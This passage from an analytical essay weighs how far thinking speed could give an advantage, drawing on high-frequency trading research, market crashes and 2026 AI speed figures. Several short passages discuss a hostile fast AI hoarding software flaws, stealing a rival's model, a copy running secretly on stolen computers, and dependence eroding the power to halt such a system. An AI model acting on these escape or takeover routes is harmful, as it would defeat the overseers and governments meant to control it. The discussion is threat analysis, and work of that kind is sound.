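Some stock-market trades require almost no judgment in the moment. Suppose the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago. For an instant, a fund in New York that tracks the same index still has its old price. Anyone who sees the jump knows to buy the fund, and whoever buys first makes the profit. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

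The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this trade between 2005 and 2011. According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, the median opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7 over that period but remained just as profitable. Reacting faster did not make each opportunity more profitable, because the profit depends on how far the price jumps. Rivals matched each gain in speed, much as Weisiger expects armies to find answers to new weapons.

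Ordinary market records leave out failed attempts, so they don't show who lost a race. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015. They looked for moments when several traders tried to take or cancel the same offer and some failed. A typical large company's shares had 537 such races a day, about one a minute. These races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for more than a fifth of trading by value.

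On average, the winner beat the first loser by 79 millionths of a second. The most common margin was between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and light travels at most three kilometres in that time. In about 4% of races, the first message to arrive lost because random delays inside the exchange let a later one overtake it.

In such races, everyone already knows the right move, so a tiny lead in speed can be decisive. A firm that responds in half its nearest rival's time wins the same prize as one that responds 1% sooner. In chess, by contrast, the smaller of Braun's two networks needed about 130 times as many searches as the larger one to play equally well.

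The six most successful firms won 82% of the races but also accounted for 87% of the losses. The fastest firms were so close in speed that any of them might win a given race. Firms outside the top six rarely won. They provided 58% of the offers that racers took, so much of the activity consisted of fast firms profiting from slower ones.

The slower firms nevertheless stayed in business. A firm that expects to lose to faster traders occasionally can charge slightly more on its other trades. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races act as a tax of 0.42 basis points on trading, or £42 for every million pounds traded. The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of them the winner's trade would have shown a loss a second later.

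The many small wins from trading faster are estimated to total about $5 billion a year across all the world's stock markets. A single firm that won every race would earn less than 0.3% of what the world's governments spend on their armed forces, and it would have to share that with the suppliers of its cables, radio links and computers. A fast mind could make money this way at first, but it would need many other sources of income before it could outspend a large country.

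### Fast mistakes

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered much of the loss almost as quickly. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the crash began when an investment firm set out to sell $4.1 billion of index contracts in an already nervous market. The firm's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

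High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and began trading them among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The program finished selling in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the firm more than five hours.

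Researchers still dispute how much that one sale mattered, and US prosecutors later also blamed a London trader who had placed fake orders. But the feedback between volume and selling could occur without anyone intending harm. Each program followed a rule that would have worked on an ordinary day, and events moved too fast for anyone to notice that the day was unusual.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had a simpler failure on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had copied new software to only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened, the eighth server ran an old program that kept sending orders after it had already filled customers' requests. It made four million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

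Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, so the old program ran on those servers too and the losses grew. A clerk making one trade a minute would have needed 33 working years to make four million trades, and somebody would surely have noticed the mistake in the first hour.

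Unlike these programs, a speed superintelligence would have human judgment as well as speed, so it would probably notice within a moment that it was buying high and selling low. But it would miss some mistakes, as people do, and its owners would then, like Knight's staff, be trying to understand a problem while it got worse.

### Slowing everyone down

During the crash of 2010, an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the index contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. For several minutes, some individual shares still traded at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Within about five weeks, US regulators approved a new rule to pause trading in any major share that moved too sharply.

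The five-second pause was too short for a committee to discuss anything. It worked because people had written the rule beforehand and because it gave other buyers time to respond.

Frequent batch auctions go further by removing most of the reward for being first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013), a submission to the US futures regulator, proposed them. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, then carries out all the trades at a single price. Suppose a slow trader is offering a share at £10.00 when news makes it worth £10.02. In today's markets, the first buyer to arrive gains two pence. In a batch auction, the fast buyers arrive in the same batch and bid against one another until the price nears £10.02, so most of the gain goes to the slow seller.

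A faster trader still wins if the news arrives so late in the interval that only it has time to respond. If its lead is d and the interval is b, the chance of this is about

d / b,

as long as d is smaller than b. With a lead of 10 millionths of a second and an interval of a tenth of a second, the chance is 1 in 10,000. But a person who reacts a full second later than a machine gets no protection from this auction, because the lead is longer than the interval.

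Budish and colleagues also expected batching to give firms less reason to sacrifice software reliability for speed, and to make small crashes less likely. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

The same idea could apply to slower decisions. If bids for a contract close after a week, a fast mind gains nothing by deciding first, but it still has the advantage of fitting more thinking into that week. Pauses have the same limitation, because they stop both parties from acting but not from thinking.

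### Who can change the rules

Exchanges can impose such rules because traders need access to the exchanges' computers. An exchange knows who sent each order and can refuse an order or cancel a trade, and regulators can fine anyone who tries to evade the rules. DeepMind had even more control over AlphaStar because it owned the program whose actions it was limiting.

Reform is difficult even in markets. The United States had 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other places to trade shares when Aquilina and colleagues wrote, so an exchange that slowed its customers down risked losing them to a competitor. They note that the winners of races also have good reason to defend the existing rules. Regulators in many countries have investigated high-speed trading but have not broadly agreed on what to do about it.

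A slower party can change the rules if it controls something the faster party needs and can enforce a limit on everyone who might supply it. It must also act before the faster party has enough money or influence to block the change. A government could limit how often a company's AI system may bid for public contracts, because the company wants the contracts. Limiting an enemy's AI system in a war, or a copy running secretly on stolen computers, would be much harder.

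Dependence on a fast system can also gradually take away the power to stop it. If a country's hospitals, power grid and banks all relied on one such system, the government might still have the legal right to suspend it but would hesitate to do so. The right to halt a market is useful partly because a country can manage without share trading for an afternoon.

### The race to repair software flaws

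In computer security, no one can pause activity the way an exchange can halt trading. An attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program can exploit it until its maintainers write a fix and users install it. AI has made such flaws much easier to find.

Repairs are harder to speed up because maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm that each reported flaw is real, fix it without breaking anything else, and test the result.

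Security researchers know of attacks on only a small share of recorded flaws. Besides a flaw, attackers need a worthwhile target that runs the faulty software, a reliable way to exploit the flaw, and people or programs to carry out the attack. Many flaws are also too minor to be worth exploiting.

Even if attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, they can still carry out many attacks if the total grows. If they exploit one flaw in a hundred, doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 raises the number exploited from 500 to 1,000. The true share may also be higher than it looks, since some of the newest flaws have not yet had time to attract attackers. Researchers can also count only the attacks they learn about, and careful intruders would try to avoid detection.

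Past attacks are even weaker evidence of what a fast mind could do as an attacker. Many people who find software flaws report them so that they can be fixed. A hostile mind would keep its discoveries secret and could prepare attacks on many targets before using any of them. To measure how much speed matters, researchers would need to know when someone found each flaw, when an attacker first used it, and when most users had installed the fix. If, as AI improved, attackers increasingly used flaws before most users had installed the fix, speed would be giving them a growing advantage.

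### When an opening lasts just long enough

Whether speed decides a contest depends on how long each opportunity lasts. If an opportunity ends before the slow side can act, only the fast side can use it. If both sides have time to act, judgment and resources matter more, unless whoever acts first wins. If it ends before either side can think, the side that already has a suitable response ready will win.

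Suppose a ministry needs a week to decide how to respond to a crisis. A mind of equal judgment at 50 times human speed needs about 3.4 hours, and one at 1,000 times human speed needs about ten minutes. The first mind has a clear advantage over the ministry in any crisis that lasts between 3.4 hours and a week. The only additional crises the second mind can react to in time are those that last between ten minutes and 3.4 hours. How much the extra speed matters depends on how many important opportunities are that brief.

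The ministry can narrow the gap by preparing well enough to respond in a day instead of a week. The mind running at 50 times human speed would then no longer be the only one able to act on openings that last between a day and a week. New rules can also make openings last longer, as a compulsory waiting period does for the sale of a company.

The fast side also has to be able to act in time. Deciding sooner doesn't let a Street Fighter character throw a punch sooner, or a ship leave port before its crew is aboard. The fast side's decisions must gain more than they lose, unlike those of the 7-billion-parameter trading model. And the prize must be large, or come up often enough for the gains to add up.

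Speed is most dangerous when the opportunity is brief, the gain is large and nobody can reverse the result. The theft of a rival's most advanced AI model fits this description. An intruder might need only hours to copy the model, the victim might take days to notice, and no court or regulator could take back what the thief had learned. A surprise attack on a country's nuclear forces fits less well, because the missiles take time to arrive and some of the country's warheads would probably survive.

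## How fast AI systems run today and whether one holder could keep the lead

Whether anyone could use such brief openings depends on how fast real AI systems think. Developers and testers usually report how fast the systems write, in tokens per second. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis reports 45 tokens per second for that OpenAI model at its highest setting. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, it reports 62.2 for Anthropic's September 2026 model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5.

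A token is about three-quarters of an English word. The table converts these rates into words and compares them with rough human rates. The last row shows the rate OpenAI plans for GPT-5.6 Sol on special chips.

| | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| A person typing | | 40 |
| A person speaking | | 150 |
| A person reading silently | | 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 | 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 2,400 |
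| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on special chips | 750 | 34,000 |

Fable 5.1 writes about 70 times as fast as a person types, 19 times as fast as a person talks and 12 times as fast as a person reads. None of these numbers is its speed-up factor, because people do much of their thinking without words, while a reasoning model does much of its thinking by writing, including false starts. The model also reads far faster than it writes. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can read several books in seconds, whereas a person needs about six hours for one book of 90,000 words. The same model could be thousands of times as fast as a lawyer at reading a contract, but have a far smaller speed advantage in deciding whether to sign it.

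A model can also take longer on a task without generating text more slowly. GPT-6 Astra produces 45 to 49 tokens per second at every effort setting, but an average test task takes it 3.1 minutes on the lowest setting and 19.2 minutes on the highest, mainly because it writes five times as much on the highest.

### Whole jobs against the clock

Timing a whole job avoids these problems if we know how long people would take to do it. In August 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check step by step. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes the software platform the agents used, reports that they finished in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code. According to SiliconANGLE, mathematicians had expected the job to take several years.

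Much of that gain came from running many agents at once. SiliconANGLE reports that there were several dozen, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts their output at about six billion tokens. The agents ran on an unreleased model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.1's public rate, a single copy would need three years just to write that many tokens, which is close to the time mathematicians expected people to need. Together, the agents averaged 6,300 tokens per second, as much as 100 copies would produce at that rate. For several dozen agents to produce that much, either the unreleased model ran faster than Fable 5.1 does for customers, or some agents ran several copies at once.

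Nobody has published the real figures, but a rough calculation can separate speed from the number of agents. Suppose ten people would have needed four years, or 80,000 working hours, and 50 agents worked for all 264 hours of the 11 days, or 13,200 agent-hours. Each agent then did about six hours of human work per clock hour, and the 50 together did about 300. If the human project had needed 40 people, each agent would have done about 24 hours of human work per clock hour. That is still below 50, and it counts as speed the time the model saved by already knowing things a mathematician would have had to look up.

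The many agents also had to be organised. DAPLab says early attempts without its platform failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and did the same work twice.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a bigger job, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents produced a computer-checked version in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of code. People steered much of the work. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. There may have been nearly as many people as agents, though the people may not all have worked on it throughout. The 24 days measure how fast a company using AI did the job, so we can infer little from them about the speed of any one mind.

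A team led from Tsinghua University had been working on the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria. *China Science Daily* (2026) reports that one theorem the system formalised rests on a network of 30,298 statements, and that the longest chain in which each statement depends on the one before has 458 layers. If every statement took equally long, no number of agents could finish more than about 66 times as fast as one agent (30,298/458). In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast. It formalised four theorems in about seven months, while 15 people had spent six years on one of them.

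Some results need far less labour. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function in two sessions, using 31 million output tokens. One copy running at Fable 5.1's rate could generate that many tokens in under six days.

### What holds a single model back

Adding copies is easier than making one copy faster, because a language model writes one token after another and each depends on those before it. For every token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters, the stored numbers it uses at that step, out of memory. If those parameters take up M bytes and the memory delivers B bytes per second, one copy writing a token at a time can't exceed

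B / M

tokens per second. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, on a chip that reads 8 trillion bytes per second. It can write at most 80 tokens per second, however quickly the chip does arithmetic.

Engineers can raise this limit by building a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. K2 Horizon, one of the fastest models on the market, has 375 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for each token, so its limit on the same chip would be about 350 tokens per second, instead of 21 if it used them all. Engineers can also store each number less precisely, as in the Street Fighter tests. According to Kang and colleagues, 8-bit numbers make a model up to two times as fast as 16-bit numbers do, and 4-bit numbers make it up to four times as fast but lower the quality of its output.

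Splitting the model among many chips that all read their shares of the parameters at once also speeds up generation. The chips then have to exchange results many times per token, and with enough chips those delays cancel the gain. Some specialized chips keep the parameters in much faster memory beside the arithmetic units, but each holds so little that a large model needs many chips. A small model can also draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which works best when the text is predictable.

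Higher speed usually costs more per token because fewer customers share each reading of the model's parameters from memory. Suppose one step takes 12.5 milliseconds to read the parameters, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each conversation the chip is serving. With 100 conversations, a step takes 22.5 milliseconds and produces 100 tokens. With ten, it takes 13.5 milliseconds and produces ten tokens. Each customer's text then arrives 1.7 times as fast, but each token takes six times as much chip time.

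Anthropic already sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast and costs $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. By Amdahl's law, an agent that normally spends half its time waiting for programs to run would finish only about 1.4 times as fast in this mode. Even the 750 tokens per second planned for GPT-5.6 Sol is only 12 times Fable 5.1's ordinary rate.

### Whether speed would arrive without quality

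Buying a faster service doesn't change the quality of a model's answers, but most other ways of getting an answer sooner make it worse. The table shows how much GPT-6 Astra gains from more time on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The index combines scores from nine tests, which cover coding, science and office work, among other things. Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of Models* explains that the times are based on how much text a model writes and how fast it writes, so they leave out any wait for other programs.

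| Effort setting | Minutes per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 19.2 | 57 |

The first doubling of time adds nine points and the last adds two, much as extra thinking time brings shrinking gains in chess.

The gap between different models is wider. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* put Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 65, at 41.5 minutes per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took 1.6 minutes, 26 times as fast, and scored 12. It was among the four fastest models by output speed in another Artificial Analysis ranking, along with K2 Horizon and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 18 and 14 on the leaderboard. GPT-6 Luna on its low setting took 0.6 minutes per task, so models on sale already differ 69-fold in speed, though models of equal judgment do not.

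Slower systems do not always score higher, though. Solar Pro 4 took over an hour per task and scored 14, while the second-highest scorer in the table scored 62 in a third of the time Fable 5.2 took.

A new generation of models can improve both capability and speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

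Other developers have used their gains to improve quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 had the highest scores on a test of professional work but used far more tokens than most rivals. A developer whose new model needs fewer steps to reach a given answer can let it finish sooner or work longer on harder problems. Customers with hard problems will often prefer that it work longer.

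If each generation were about 1.9 times as fast as the last, as Astra is compared with Sol, a 50-fold speedup would take six generations. The models would presumably also become much better in that time. Special chips could deliver part of the speed sooner, but the first mind to think 50 times as fast as people will probably also have better judgment. If its holder then outmanoeuvred everyone else, it would be hard to tell whether speed or judgment was responsible.

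### How soon rivals would have the same speed

A customer can't keep a lead in speed by buying something its rivals can also buy. Anthropic sells fast mode through its own platform and through Google's and Microsoft's. If Fable 5.2 normally writes as fast as Fable 5.1, one copy running continuously in fast mode for six months would produce about 2.5 billion tokens, and that output would cost about $200,000. Input would add to the cost if an agent kept rereading its files, but any government and most large companies could still afford it.

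Developers have a better chance of keeping a lead because they can keep a model to themselves, but their public leads have been short. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis found that by 9 September, GPT-6 Astra had tied it on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. They matter to a rival that fears losing access to closed models, because no supplier can switch them off. But they may lag further in speed than in quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of several models, scored 46 and took 37 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra on its medium setting scored 52 in less than a fifth of the time. A rival that downloads the weights also needs the chips and engineers to run the model quickly.

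A developer's private lead is harder to see. Anthropic's agents began the Fermat proof on 7 August with a model about as good as Fable 5.1, so the company had such a model at least several weeks before its customers did. At 50 times human speed, a month's lead would amount to about four years of subjective time. Outsiders can only guess how much better or faster the best unreleased models are today, and a developer that wanted a strategic advantage would have good reason to keep that secret.

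Developers and governments also have very unequal amounts of computing power, but having more gives a larger lead in the number of copies than in their speed. The chip in the example above could run 100 copies at the ordinary speed or one copy only 1.8 times as fast, with each token using 56 times as much of the chip's time. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents, so a holder with many chips would probably use them to run a collective, which would face all the difficulties of dividing work.

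Falling costs erode this advantage too. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the leader's present workload in about 20 months. The leader would have advanced further by then, which matters in a direct contest but less for a rival that only needs enough thinking to defend itself.

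### What a six-month lead is worth

If one holder nevertheless got a mind that runs at 50 times human speed six months before anyone else, that mind would experience 25 subjective years before a rival's equivalent started work. That figure overstates the holder's advantage.

Rivals could use fast AI systems of their own in the meantime. If their best system ran at 25 times human speed, it would have 12.5 subjective years to the leader's 25. They also have more people. The leader's system, running without rest, would do 219,000 hours of thinking in those six months. A ministry with 5,000 staff works that many hours in just over a week, though the staff help only with work that can be divided among them.

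The mind would also have only half a year of news, test results and replies from other people to think about. On a project where thinking takes up 60% of people's time, it would do in that half year what takes people about 15 months.

Some of the leader's work would also lose value when better models arrived. If a rival's later model needed half as many steps to reach the same results, the rival could repeat six months of the leader's work in three. It might not have to repeat all of that work, because results leak, and knowing that something is possible saves a rival from searching in the wrong places.

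Six months at 50 times human speed amounts to 25 years of working time. The leader's advantage would be closest to a full 25 years in work that is nearly all thought and easy to keep secret, such as looking for flaws in copies of a rival's software. AI research is also a concern, because its results can extend the lead. If the leader's whole research staff worked at 50 times human speed, the two rules for how faster researchers affect discovery imply that it would make 23 to 43 months of ordinary progress in those six months.

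A rival that then acquired the same speed would need about five months to reach the point where the leader had been, assuming it had made ordinary progress in the meantime. By then the leader would have moved another five months ahead, so the gap in time would stay about the same, and it would represent a great deal of progress. The gap would widen if the leader's discoveries made its researchers even faster, or if the leader used those months to keep the rival from getting the model or the chips. It would close if the leader reached a limit that more thinking couldn't overcome, such as the time a training run takes, and the rival caught up while the leader waited.
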